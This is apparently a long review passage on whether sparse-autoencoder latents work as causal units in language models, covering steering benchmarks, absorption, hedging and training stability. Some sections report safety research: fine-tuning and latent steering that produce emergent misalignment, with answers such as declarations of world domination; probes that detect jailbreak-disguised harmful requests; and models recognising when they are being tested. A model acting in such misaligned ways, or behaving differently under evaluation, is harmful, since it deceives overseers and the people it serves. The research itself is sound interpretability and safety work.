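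A benchmark based on ablation did worse. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) adapts the SHIFT experiment and measures how much ablating the latents linked to an unwanted concept reduces a classifier's bias. Chanin built a perfect dictionary from the true features, and it scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. With 500 latents ablated, SAEs with more accurate directions tended to score lower (a rank correlation of −0.64). On Gemma-2-2B, scores at this setting fell as the SAEs trained. A test that uses interventions can therefore still be a bad measure of whether the latents are good causal units.

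### SAEs trained on random transformers

Another control is to train ordinary SAEs on a randomised language model. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* does this for Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Some versions had their initial, untrained weights. In others, the researchers replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, sometimes including the token embeddings. They trained TopK SAEs on all the versions and had Llama 3.1 70B label 100 latents from each.

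The labelling scores were similar in the larger models, but in the smallest model the random versions scored somewhat worse. Scores fell to about chance only in a further control, which gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared.

That control suggests why the random models did so well. A random transformer still receives the same vector each time it reads the same token. Suppose the input is x = Dz, where z is a sparse list of what is present and the columns of D are the corresponding directions. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, which has new directions but the same sparse list. An SAE can find these directions even though the model has learned nothing. A transformer's layers are nonlinear, but in small experiments random networks seemed to preserve or even increase this sparse structure.

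The latents from random models were simple, such as those for "trainers", "papers" and "small". The researchers measured this by calculating how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. In the trained models the spread increased in later layers, while in the random models most latents stayed tied to one or a few tokens. Only the trained models had latents that were active on many different tokens and still had accurate labels.

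Commenters in the online discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* made much the same point about an earlier version of the paper. A label such as "active on this token" is the easiest to predict, so a high average score can hide a large difference in what the latents represent. They also pointed out that Anthropic had tried a random one-layer model in 2023 and found many single-token latents, but could not make sense of most of the others.

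These replies defend SAEs convincingly, and the paper does not claim that SAEs find nothing in trained models. But they do not answer the criticism of the labelling score. An average score alone does not rule out that most of the latents detect single tokens. Running interventions on a random transformer would not help much either, because such a model has no meaningful behaviour for a latent to mediate.

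### A matching direction that does nothing

A latent may never respond to a true feature even when its decoder direction matches that feature almost perfectly. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) demonstrates this in a toy network that compresses 32 features into 8 dimensions. The network kept 22 of the features. Bal trained SAEs with 128 latents on the network's activations, matched each of the 22 features to the latent with the most similar decoder direction, and ablated that latent on inputs where only the matched feature was present.

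One SAE used 4 latents per activation and the other, which was deliberately poor, used 13, although only 1.6 of the 32 features were active on average. In the poor SAE, 17 of the 22 matched latents (77%) were inert, meaning they were never active when their feature was present, so ablating them did nothing. According to the abstract, up to 77% of features that pass a standard threshold, a cosine similarity of 0.90, are inert. But only one of the 17 inert latents passed that threshold, and most of the others were bad matches.

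Bal then repeated the experiment with exactly reproducible training. In the better SAE, all 22 features passed the bar, and 2 of their latents were inert. In the poor one, 18 features passed, and 3 of their latents were inert. The original version of the poor SAE had recovered only about a tenth of the features. Bal attributes the change to numerical details of training, but the change is far larger than the variation between the original runs, so neither count reliably estimates how common inert latents are.

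The inert latents in the better SAE resulted from how latents were matched to features. The toy network stores some features in pairs that point in opposite directions, as in the earlier example where h = f₁ − f₂. The matching ignored signs, so it assigned both features in a pair to the same latent, but a latent's value cannot be negative. One such latent had a direction with a cosine similarity of −0.9997 to feature 8, yet it was active every time feature 1 was present and never when feature 8 was. Ablating it had no effect on feature 8, while forcing it to a negative value raised feature 8's output by about 310 times the average change in the other features' outputs.

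This result is partly an artefact of the matching. The better SAE reconstructs activations fairly well, so other latents probably represent feature 8 when it is present, and a match that took signs into account might have found one. The latent also never takes the negative value on its own. Checking whether a matched latent is active when its concept is present is still worthwhile, because it takes a single pass through the encoder and would have caught every one of these cases.

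Bal also tried the method on a public SAE for GPT-2 small, with 83 concepts defined by handwritten prompts. The true concept directions in GPT-2 small are unknown, so he estimated each one from the difference between average activations with and without the concept, and lowered the passing threshold to 0.5. Only 7 concepts passed, and one of the matched latents was inert. One latent was the closest match for 8 concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. It may respond to something these prompts share, or the estimated directions may be poor.

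## Does steering a latent change only what its label says?

In the best-known latent intervention, from May 2024, Templeton and colleagues set the Golden Gate Bridge latent in Claude 3 Sonnet to ten times its highest recorded value. The model then described itself as the bridge. A steered version, Golden Gate Claude, was briefly available to the public and brought up the bridge in answer to unrelated questions. Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* that this demonstration was qualitative and did not systematically compare the method with others. The demonstration showed that one latent can control what a model writes about, but steering the latent also changed how the model described itself.

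### Persona latents

Fine-tuning a language model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used an SAE to look for its cause in OpenAI's GPT-4o.

The researchers fine-tuned the model on incorrect advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. Then they ran the original and fine-tuned models on 44 prompts that tend to bring out misaligned answers, and ranked the SAE's 2.1 million latents by how much their average value had risen after fine-tuning. They steered the original model with each of the top 1,000 latents and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly.

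One of the ten latents was labeled "toxic persona." Adding its decoder direction at every token made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Both results used the strongest steering that kept incoherent answers to 10% or less.

The researchers chose these ten latents for their effect on misalignment, so their success is weak evidence about latents in general. The suppression result is more convincing because the same latents worked in several separately fine-tuned models. But the experiment didn't test whether labels predict effects, because the researchers interpreted the latents after seeing what steering did.

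In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) used labels to help choose which latents to steer. They fine-tuned four open models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice and compared them with copies fine-tuned on good advice in the same fields. From the latents that differed most between the two, they picked about 30 per model with labels such as jailbreaks, manipulation or sarcasm.

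Only 20% of the latents chosen by label caused misalignment when steered. The strongest, a Gemma 3 27B latent for a "harmful jailbreak persona", raised the misalignment rate to 62%, while fine-tuning had reached at most 35%. The control was to steer 50 random latents per model, drawn from the same pool of latents that had changed most. In Gemma 2, Llama and Qwen, the random latents produced an average misalignment rate of 0.06–0.20%, compared with 2.2–4.6% for those chosen by label. The reported averages do not cover Gemma 3, the source of the 62% result. A suitable label therefore makes a latent much more likely to cause misalignment, but most latents with such labels do not cause it.

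The misalignment rate also combines different kinds of behaviour. Three Gemma 2 latents each raised it above 30%. On the same prompt, one led to declarations of world domination, another to rigid rules about gender, and the third to calls for mass mobilisation.

The latents that caused the most misalignment did not always suppress it best. Subtracting one Gemma 2 latent cut the misalignment rate in the fine-tuned models to about 1%, but subtracting Qwen's strongest latent did not restore good behaviour across the three fields. Raising a latent can be enough to produce a behaviour that fine-tuning produces in some other way.

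Companies also use steering in alignment assessments of their own models. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) cites Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Simple activation steering worked better than more complex methods in a Claude Sonnet model. This is a good argument for steering but a weaker one for SAEs, because researchers can often get a steering direction from a few labelled examples without an SAE.

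### AxBench

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared latents with such simpler methods. For each of four places in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, they took 500 concepts from the labels of public Gemma Scope latents, so every concept had a latent that was supposed to represent it. For the methods that need training data, they prepared 144 examples per concept, half with the concept and half without.

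Each method had to work the concept into the model's answers to ordinary instructions. The researchers tried 14 strengths on five instructions and scored the best strength on five others. A language model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

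A zero on any part makes the overall score zero. An answer that gets 1 for the concept and 2 for each of the other two parts scores 3 / (1 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 1.5.

Difference-in-means, the simplest of the competing methods, subtracts the average activation without the concept from the average with it and steers along the resulting direction. ReFT-r1 learns a single direction for both detection and steering. LoRA and LoReFT are forms of fine-tuning that train few parameters. The table also gives each method's AUROC for detecting a concept in text.

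| Method | Steering, all four places | Steering, 9B layer 20 | Steering, 9B layer 31 | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 1.075 | 1.072 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT | 0.741 | 0.777 | 0.764 | – |
| LoRA | 0.615 | 0.602 | 0.580 | – |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.630 | 0.401 | 0.938 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.239 | 0.322 | 0.158 | 0.942 |
| SAE latent, chosen by label | 0.165 | 0.191 | 0.140 | 0.695 |
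| SAE latent, chosen by examples | 0.157 | 0.186 | 0.143 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.108 | 0.099 | 0.940 |

The average SAE score of 0.165 means that at least 83% of the answers scored zero, because the lowest score above zero is 1, for an answer that gets 1 on every part.

Using the labelled examples to choose latents greatly improved detection but did not improve steering. Linear probes were among the best detectors but steered worse than the latents. Both results fit the earlier finding that what activates a latent is a poor guide to its effects.

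Wu and colleagues attribute part of the SAEs' poor performance to the labels, which came from an automatic pipeline that tends to describe single tokens and miss more abstract concepts. If a label is wrong, the benchmark scores the latent on a concept it doesn't represent.

### Better latents, better labels

With the output-score filter described earlier, Arad and colleagues got SAE latents to beat ReFT-r1's published score at layer 31 and reach 87% of it at layer 20. But even their unfiltered latents scored well above the SAE latents in the table. They suggest that different instructions or an unstable judge caused the difference. At layer 31, this unexplained difference is three times as large as the gain from filtering. Comparing their filtered latents with other methods' scores from the original run is therefore risky, since those methods might also score higher if rerun.

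Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced the labels with topic tags, such as "baseball", that users had given to posts on eleven Stack Exchange forums. They matched each tag to latents that were often active on posts with that tag and seldom on others, kept up to 50 matches per forum, and steered Gemma-2-9B with the matched latents. On several forums, the latents scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but below prompting.

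The concepts differed from those in AxBench and were probably easier, because prompting also scored higher on them. But latents came close to prompting on the part of the score that measures only the concept, so most of the remaining gap must lie in fluency and in following the instruction. This pattern fits the researchers' description of steering as "controlled damage" to the model.

The researchers chose a separate strength for each latent, and say that AxBench used one strength for all. But according to Wu and colleagues, AxBench also chose a separate strength for each concept, using five instructions instead of about 15. The choice of strength is therefore unlikely to explain much of the improvement, which the researchers attribute to how they selected and labelled latents. Removing the filter for output effects made only a modest difference, so well-labelled latents often had the expected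 effect even when nobody had selected for it. We can't infer from this how a typical latent behaves, because the pipeline kept only the best matches out of about 131,000.

### Success against coherence

Stronger steering makes a concept more likely to appear, but it also damages the text. Bhalla and colleagues measured this trade-off in GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. They steered towards ten simple topics, including coffee, chess and San Francisco, on 210 open-ended prompts. They counted an intervention as successful if the word appeared within 30 tokens. A language model rated the text's coherence, and its ratings agreed well with people's ratings (correlations of 0.71–0.94).

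Edits made with SAEs succeeded only when they were large. The most effective internal method was a version of the logit lens that changes the activation along the directions for particular output tokens. This method and a trained variant succeeded about 50–60% of the time while keeping coherence close to normal. Prompting did better than every internal method, though GPT-2 was excluded from that comparison because it cannot follow instructions.

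The set-up favours the logit lens because success meant producing a particular word, which a logit-lens edit directly promotes. It also disadvantages SAEs by omitting the error term, which damages the activation even before any latent is changed. None of the internal methods was reliable on harder concepts (religion, gendered language and French). For example, one SAE intervention for religion made the model output the claim that the piano is a Christian Muslim.

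Like AxBench, the study attributes much of the problem to labels. A latent labelled as references to coffee sometimes represented beans and coffee beans instead, so raising it only sometimes produced the word "coffee".

### Detecting harmful requests

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested SAEs on a practical task: detecting harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B, including requests disguised with jailbreaks. They trained classifiers and tested them on datasets and jailbreaks that were not in the training data. They expected a classifier based on a few latents to generalise better than an ordinary probe, because it would be less able to learn accidental patterns.

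A linear probe on the activations was almost perfect even on unfamiliar data, with an AUROC above 0.999. Single latents could not fit even the training data. Classifiers using about 20 latents could, but they did clearly worse on unfamiliar data. Fine-tuning the SAE on chat conversations closed about half of the gap.

Part of the missing information was in the error term. A linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction scored about 0.002 below one on the original activations when the test data resembled the training data, and 0.04–0.05 below when it didn't.

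These experiments tested only detection, but they affect what we can expect from steering. If no small set of latents captures harmful intent, there may be no latent that changes only harmful intent when steered. Smith and colleagues could not tell whether the SAE had missed the concept or whether the model builds it from many simpler concepts. In the second case, even a perfect SAE would not have a latent for it.

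The latents did help the DeepMind team find a flaw in the data. A latent that responded to question marks was one of the best at separating harmless from harmful prompts, because only the harmless set contained questions. But in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that simple methods without an SAE could detect such flaws about as well. Together with AxBench and other negative results, these findings led the team to give basic SAE research a lower priority. They still recommend SAEs for exploring unexplained model behaviour.

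### Three ways for steering to fail

Steering a latent can have no effect, the wrong effect, or the right effect along with side effects. These failures have different causes, but most benchmark scores do not distinguish between them.

Steering a latent has no effect if the behaviour stays the same at every strength that leaves the text readable. This was true of most of the candidates that Vetter and colleagues chose by label, and of the latent for "primary" in the section on choosing latents. Because the label may already describe the latent's activity accurately, it helps to choose latents by their effect on the output rather than to improve the label.

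Sometimes steering a latent reliably changes the output, but not in the way its label suggests. Arad and colleagues steered a latent labeled "mission" and got text full of the word "statement", presumably because the two words often appear together. In such cases the label is wrong, but the latent may still be a good mediator of something else, and a label based on its effects would fix the problem.

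When steering a latent has side effects, the intended concept appears, but other things change too. Neither remedy is enough in this case, because the label describes only part of what the latent does.

An overall AxBench score of zero could come from a zero for the concept, fluency or instructions. A zero for the concept could mean that steering the latent had no effect or that it had the wrong effect. The fluency and instruction scores detect only side effects that make the answer worse, so if steering for science also put every sentence into the passive voice, the answers could still get full marks.

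### Measuring side effects on other concepts

In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller and colleagues looked for exactly this kind of side effect. They used a grammar to generate about 382,000 sentences with labels for four concepts:

| Concept | Values |
|---|---|
| Voice | Active, passive |
| Tense | Present, past |
| Sentiment | Positive, neutral, negative |
| Domain | News, science, fantasy, other |

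They trained ReLU and TopK SAEs on the middle layers of Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. On the last layer, they also trained sparse shift autoencoders (SSAEs), which learn from the difference between the activations of two sentences. By changing how often they sampled certain sentences, they could make positive sentiment and science more or less correlated in the training data.

For each of the eleven values, they found the latent whose activity correlated with it best, set that latent to five times its maximum on the training data, and added the error term back. Probes on the model's last layer then estimated how far the edit had shifted the log-odds of every value. (The log-odds of a probability p are log(p/(1 − p)).) The selectivity of the latent for value i is

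selectivity = |Δᵢ| / Σⱼ |Δⱼ|

where Δᵢ is the shift in its own value and the sum covers all values of the other three concepts. The sum leaves out the other values of the same concept, because a sentence that moves towards the past tense has to move away from the present.

Selectivity is 1 when steering a latent shifts its labeled value as much as all the unrelated values combined, and it grows without limit as the side effects shrink to zero. If steering for the past tense shifts its log-odds by 3 and shifts each of the nine values of voice, sentiment and domain by 0.5, the selectivity is 3 / (9 × 0.5) = 0.67, even though each side effect is only a sixth as large as the main effect.

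The table gives the average selectivity, with the best latent in brackets. "Weak" means a correlation of 0.1 between science and positive sentiment in the SAE's training data, and "strong" means a correlation of 0.9.

| SAE | Pythia, weak | Pythia, strong | Gemma, weak | Gemma, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.29 (0.38) | 0.31 (0.41) | 0.25 (0.36) | 0.29 (0.52) |
| TopK | 0.84 (1.01) | 0.53 (0.76) | 0.45 (0.60) | 0.67 (0.85) |
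| SSAE | 0.29 (0.50) | 0.50 (1.29) | 0.37 (0.80) | 0.36 (0.83) |

Each latent's sum includes seven to nine unrelated values. The average unrelated value shifts about 40–50% as far as the intended one at a selectivity of 0.29, and about 13–17% as far at 0.84. The formula also tends to count a side effect on voice or tense twice, because a shift towards the passive is also a shift away from the active.

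The low ReLU scores are weak evidence about SAEs in general, because these ReLU SAEs were hardly sparse. About 45% of their latents were active at a time in Pythia and half in Gemma, compared with about 2% and under 1% for the TopK SAEs. The TopK scores are a better guide to the SAEs that researchers normally use. They are higher, but still far below what a latent that changed only one concept would score.

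Mueller and colleagues also measured independence, which uses the same numerator but a denominator based on how much the latents for other concepts shift value i. With weakly correlated data, the averages for Pythia were 0.32 for ReLU, 0.60 for TopK and 0.42 for SSAEs, so a concept responds to many latents besides its own.

Steering a latent usually shifted both its own concept, as intended, and others. Most latents predicted only one of the concepts, while information about each concept was spread over several latents. The researchers had therefore expected that if steering failed, it would be because a single latent had too little effect on its concept.

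Their method of choosing latents does not explain the side effects either. When they chose latents by gradient attribution instead of correlation, steering had much larger effects, but selectivity fell slightly. Attribution selects latents with a large effect on the intended concept and does not penalise effects on other concepts.

### Do the side effects come from interactions?

A latent might change only what its label says when steered alone, but interfere with other latents when steered with them. To check this, Mueller and colleagues steered two latents separately and compared the sum of their effects with the effect of steering both at once. If steering the science latent raises the log-odds of science by 3 and steering the positive-sentiment latent raises them by 1, then without interference, steering both should raise them by 4.

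The predictions were almost perfect, with R² between 0.98 and 1.00 across all the SAEs, both models and strengths from 0.1 to 5 times the maximum. In this example, the unwanted shift of 1 is already there when only the sentiment latent changes, so interaction between latents does not explain it.

The effects of two latents can add up even when the latents share a direction, so the paper goes too far when it calls latents with additive effects disjoint and concludes that they act on separate subspaces. Suppose the output measure is five times the first coordinate and two latents both have the decoder direction (0.6, 0.8). Raising either latent by 1 raises the measure by 3, and raising both by 1 raises it by 6, so the effects add exactly even though the latents are interchangeable.

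Additivity is still useful in practice because it lets someone who has measured each latent's effects separately predict the effect of a combination. They might even choose a second latent whose side effects cancel those of the first.

### Was the steering too strong?

The selectivity scores all come from steering latents at five times their maximum value, which can produce activations the model never reaches on its own, so the side effects might reflect the size of the edit more than the latent's normal role.

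This objection holds only if the ratio of side effects to the main effect depends on the strength of the edit. If every effect grew in proportion to the edit, all of them would be five times as large as at the maximum, and the ratio would not change. The additivity test included weaker edits, but it does not show whether effects grow this way. A latent's main effect could level off while its side effects kept growing, and the effects of two such latents could still add up exactly.

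AxBench gives some reason to suspect that steering is more selective at moderate strengths. For every method, stronger steering made the model worse at following instructions. In the earlier of the tested layers, the concept score rose with strength and then fell, so steering past the peak weakened the concept while doing more damage to instruction following. An easy check would be to measure selectivity with the latent set to its ordinary maximum. The result is still relevant to steering in practice, since people often use strong edits, as in the Golden Gate demonstration. It is weaker evidence about what the latents do on ordinary text.

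The probes may also be unreliable on steered activations. They identified each concept accurately in ordinary sentences and performed at chance on concepts they were not trained for. But strongly steered activations differ from ordinary ones, and a probe can give a high-confidence prediction even for an activation unlike anything in its training data. The researchers show a few samples of steered text, and the intended concept usually appears in them, but there are too few samples to check for side effects.

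Some side effects of steering may come from associations the model has learned, not from the latent itself. Scientific writing, for example, uses the passive more than most prose does. The generated sentences had no such pattern, but Pythia and Gemma had already learned from ordinary text. If a model uses the topic of a passage to choose between active and passive, then steering a latent that represented only science would still shift the voice. One could test for this by changing the topic in the prompt and measuring how far the voice shifts. Steering would have to shift the voice further than that to count against the latent.

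## Why does one concept rarely correspond to one latent?

Much of the mismatch between latents and concepts in the steering experiments comes from the training loss, because the sparse code that minimizes this loss often does not give each concept its own latent.

### Splitting

Larger SAEs often split one concept across several latents. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) describe an example from *Towards Monosemanticity*. A small SAE had one latent for base64, a way of writing computer data as ordinary characters, while a larger SAE had three, one each for letters, digits and encoded text.

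*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports a simpler case in Gemma-2-2B, where one latent was active on words beginning with a lowercase l and another on words beginning with a capital L. Suppose the model has to name the first letter of 100 such words, 60 of them in lowercase, and that removing the whole concept would lower the output measure by 5 on every word. Ablating only the lowercase latent would lower the measure by 5 on those 60 words and by nothing on the other 40, for an average of 3. A researcher who had found only that latent would underestimate the concept's effect by 40%.

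To find the missing parts, the researchers added latents to a classifier one at a time and kept each one that raised the classifier's F1 score by more than 0.03. The second L latent raised it by about 0.08. Splitting is manageable when the parts are this easy to find and label, because a researcher can ablate them together.

### Absorption

Exceptions are harder to deal with when nobody would predict them from the latent's label. Chanin and colleagues gave Gemma-2-2B prompts that list words with their first letters and then ask for the first letter of a new word. One latent seemed to detect words beginning with S well, with an F1 score of 0.81. But it was inactive on "short", even though the model can spell the word and a linear probe could read the S from the same model activation.

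A latent for the word "short" supplied the missing information. Its decoder direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe's direction, about a fifth of the S latent's, but its value was about five times as large, so it added a similar amount along that direction. Ablating it lowered the logit of S, relative to the average of the other letters, by more than 6, while no other latent had an effect close to 0.5. The effect disappeared when the researchers removed the probe's direction from the latent's contribution before ablating it, so the latent affected the task through its small S component. This is an example of absorption, in which a specific latent takes over a general concept's direction and the general latent is inactive on those inputs.

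A short calculation shows why sparsity rewards this. Let f₁ be the direction for "starts with S" and f₂ the direction for "short", perpendicular and of length one. Since "short" always starts with S, the activation is either f₁ alone or f₁ + f₂. Now give the two latents these weights, where δ runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption):

| Latent | Encoder row | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|
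| "Starts with S" | f₁ − δf₂ | f₁ |
| "Short" | f₂ | f₂ + δf₁ |

On f₁ + f₂, the latents' values are 1 − δ and 1, and the reconstruction is

(1 − δ)f₁ + (f₂ + δf₁) = f₁ + f₂

The reconstruction is perfect for every δ, but the L1 penalty on this input falls from 2 to 1. If "short" makes up 5% of inputs and other S words 20%, the average penalty falls from 0.30 to 0.25. This proof assumes that the second decoder direction can grow to a length of 1.41, which isn't allowed in most SAEs. With the length fixed at one, the "short" latent's value would have to be 1.41 instead, but the average penalty would still fall to 0.27. L0 also drops from 2 to 1 on "short", so sparsity favors absorption even in SAEs without an L1 penalty. In a toy model, a BatchTopK SAE learned to absorb.

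Absorption can also be partial. When the general feature's strength varied in the toy model, its latent sometimes activated at 0.22 instead of 1. An attribution score for that latent would then be low even though the concept was fully present.

Chanin and colleagues define the absorption rate as the number of absorbed tokens divided by the number that the probe classifies correctly. They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and the rate rose with both dictionary size and sparsity. The count is conservative because it includes a token only if the general latents are completely inactive and one other latent has a much larger ablation effect than the rest. They also measured it only up to layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, after which attention has already moved information about the letter to the position where the model answers.

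The mismatch between concepts and latents can make edits unreliable. In one experiment, researchers set the latent for a word's true first letter to zero and raised the latent for another letter to its usual value. In the best SAEs, this often changed the model's answer, but it worked completely for some words and not at all for others. Edits worked better in SAEs with 16,000 latents than in those with 65,000, as one would expect if absorption were part of the cause.

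Absorption doesn't explain every case where a latent fails to activate on its concept. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) also found more absorption in wider and sparser SAEs. But in ReLU SAEs with an L0 below about 50, the latents that best matched a letter were active on only 9–70% of its words, and no other latent had absorbed the letter on the words they missed. Those SAEs had no latent for the letter. Ablation can distinguish the two cases, because ablating an absorbing latent has a large effect on the answer.

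### Hedging

Absorption gets worse as dictionaries grow, but SAEs with too few latents merge correlated concepts, as Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) show in *Feature Hedging*. Reconstruction error causes this merging, so it would happen even in an SAE with no sparsity penalty.

They analyse an SAE with a single latent and two perpendicular features, one of which occurs only with the other. For example, "fruit" might occur alone on 30% of inputs and with "apple" on 10%. If the latent's direction is exactly "fruit", or (1, 0), the SAE misses "apple" whenever it occurs, and the average squared error is 0.10. The best direction is about (0.96, 0.29), which lowers the error to 0.07 because the latent partly reconstructs "apple", although it reconstructs "fruit" slightly less well.

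On an input with "fruit" alone, this latent has the value 0.96. Ablating it changes the activation from (1, 0) to about (0.08, −0.28), which removes most of "fruit" but also introduces a negative amount of "apple". Steering with the latent adds 0.29 units of "apple" for each unit of "fruit". When two features tend to exclude each other, the latent learns a negative component instead, and raising the sparsity penalty doesn't remove that component.

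To look for hedging in real models, the researchers added 64 latents to a trained SAE, continued training, and measured how far the old decoder directions moved along the new ones. The hedging score is this movement minus the movement along 64 random directions. On Gemma-2-2B, with dictionaries of 128 to 65,536 latents, the score was much higher at 4,096 latents and below than at larger sizes, and it never reached zero. The trend is good evidence that small dictionaries hedge more. The small scores in large dictionaries are less convincing evidence of hedging, because random directions are a weak baseline, as they were in the tests of the error term.

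### Too few or too many active latents

A dictionary of the right size can still mix concepts if its L0 is wrong. In *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), Chanin and Garriga-Alonso created data with five features, two of them active on average. The first feature was positively correlated with each of the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five correctly. With an L0 of 1.8, the SAE mixed the first feature into the latents for the other four, even though training had started from the correct solution.

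In a larger example with 50 features and a true L0 of 11, they limited the SAE to 5 active latents. The trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73, while the correct dictionary under the same limit had an error of 4.88. The common practice of choosing SAEs by reconstruction error at a given L0 would therefore have rejected the correct one. With an L0 of 18, the SAE also learned mixed latents, but many of its other latents were correct.

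Negative correlations cause the most problems because they are very common in language. The paper's example is a French poetry latent that contains a negative Harry Potter component. Steering with this latent would make the model slightly less likely to mention Harry Potter, an effect nobody would guess from the label or think to test for.

The researchers suggest choosing the L0 at which decoder directions are least similar on average. This method found the correct L0 in toy models, and in Gemma-2-2B it matched the L0 with the best sparse probing results. They conclude that most commonly used SAEs have an L0 that is too low. However, a real model may not have a single correct L0, since some tokens need more active latents than others and many features may be only weakly active.

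### Latents that combine concepts

Leask and colleagues asked whether SAE latents could be canonical units, meaning units that cannot be divided further and that together form a unique, complete set. They tested completeness by moving latents from a larger GPT-2 SAE into a smaller one. Some duplicated information that the smaller SAE already had. But of the 1,536 latents in one SAE, 657 had no close match in an SAE half its size, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure". Adding such latents usually improved the smaller SAE's reconstructions.

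Larger SAEs also combine concepts. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. An SAE with six latents, one for each colour and each shape, uses two to describe a blue square. An SAE with nine latents can have one for each combination, so it uses only one. The larger SAE is sparser, but it has no latent for "blue". Ablating its "blue square" latent removes the shape along with the colour. To remove blue from every input, a researcher would have to ablate three latents, which would also remove the shapes of the blue objects.

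"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" describes a test of whether single latents combine several concepts. A second SAE, called a meta-SAE, was trained on the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE and described each direction with about four of its own 2,304 latents. The direction for Albert Einstein, for example, broke down into science, famous people, Germany, space and words beginning with E, among others. Given such a description, GPT-4o-mini picked the matching original latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

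The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so these parts do not fully describe the Einstein latent. The breakdown also does not show that the model uses the parts separately. Testing that would require an intervention, such as removing only the "Germany" part and checking whether the model still correctly states Einstein's profession.

### Do different training runs find the same latents?

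If SAEs recovered the model's own variables, a second training run should find them again. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by training SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They paired the latents of two SAEs one-to-one to maximize overall similarity, once for the encoder and once for the decoder. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

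Three later studies used the same threshold. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) trained 96 SAEs from different starting weights and compared decoder directions. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) varied the amount of training data. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) varied dictionary size and the choice of texts. It used embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector.

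| Study | What differed | Model | Latents matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Starting weights | Pythia 160M, 32,000 latents | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Starting weights | Llama 3 8B, 131,000 latents | 30% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | Starting weights | GPT-2, 16,000 latents | About 75% on average |
| Ghosh and colleagues | 50 million or 500 million tokens | Gemma-2-2B, BatchTopK | 29% |
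| Ghosh and colleagues | 50 million or 500 million tokens | Gemma-2-2B, ReLU | 47% |
| Peng and colleagues | 4,000 latents or any larger size | Two embedding models | 69–73% |
| Peng and colleagues | Training texts | Two embedding models, 16,000 latents | 26–59% |

The threshold is lenient for causal purposes. Two directions with a cosine similarity of 0.7 are about 45 degrees apart, so roughly half of each direction's squared length is perpendicular to the other. Steering with two latents that count as matching could therefore have quite different side effects.

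Frequent latents recur much more reliably than rare ones, which explains part of the spread in the table. A dictionary of 4,000 latents consists mostly of common patterns, while one of 131,000 has a long tail of rare ones. Gerasimov and colleagues found that 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. Removing the unstable latents did little harm to the model's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones to compensate for their lower activity. But this harm was averaged over ordinary text, and a latent that is active on one token in 10,000 hardly affects that average, even if a particular study depends on it.

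Unstable latents can still be meaningful. Paulo and Belrose found one for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations. Its description scored 0.87, but its partner in the other SAE responded to something unrelated. Even when they trained nine SAEs, about 35% of the latents in each had no match in any of the others.

Some remedies for one problem make another worse. Raising L0 may reduce mixing, but it increased the share of unstable latents in Gerasimov and colleagues' TopK SAEs from 5% at an L0 of 32 to 12% at an L0 of 80. ReLU SAEs were far more stable but reconstructed activations less well. Longer training improved stability up to a point, but about 8% of latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

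Good benchmark scores don't guarantee agreement either. Ghosh and colleagues' BatchTopK SAE trained on 5 million tokens came close to the 500-million-token version on reconstruction and several other measures, but only 2% of its latents matched. Even the higher match rates may overstate how consistently the method finds the same latents. In two of the paper's three example pairs, the matched latents have the same index number in both SAEs, which suggests that the runs shared their starting weights.

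When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, most latents no longer recurred across training runs. Stability therefore passes a test that automatic labelling failed, and it is useful evidence that a latent reflects something the model learned. Barez and colleagues recommend reporting it alongside reconstruction error. However, stability does not measure a latent's effects, and a bias in the training loss can push every run towards the same mixture of concepts.

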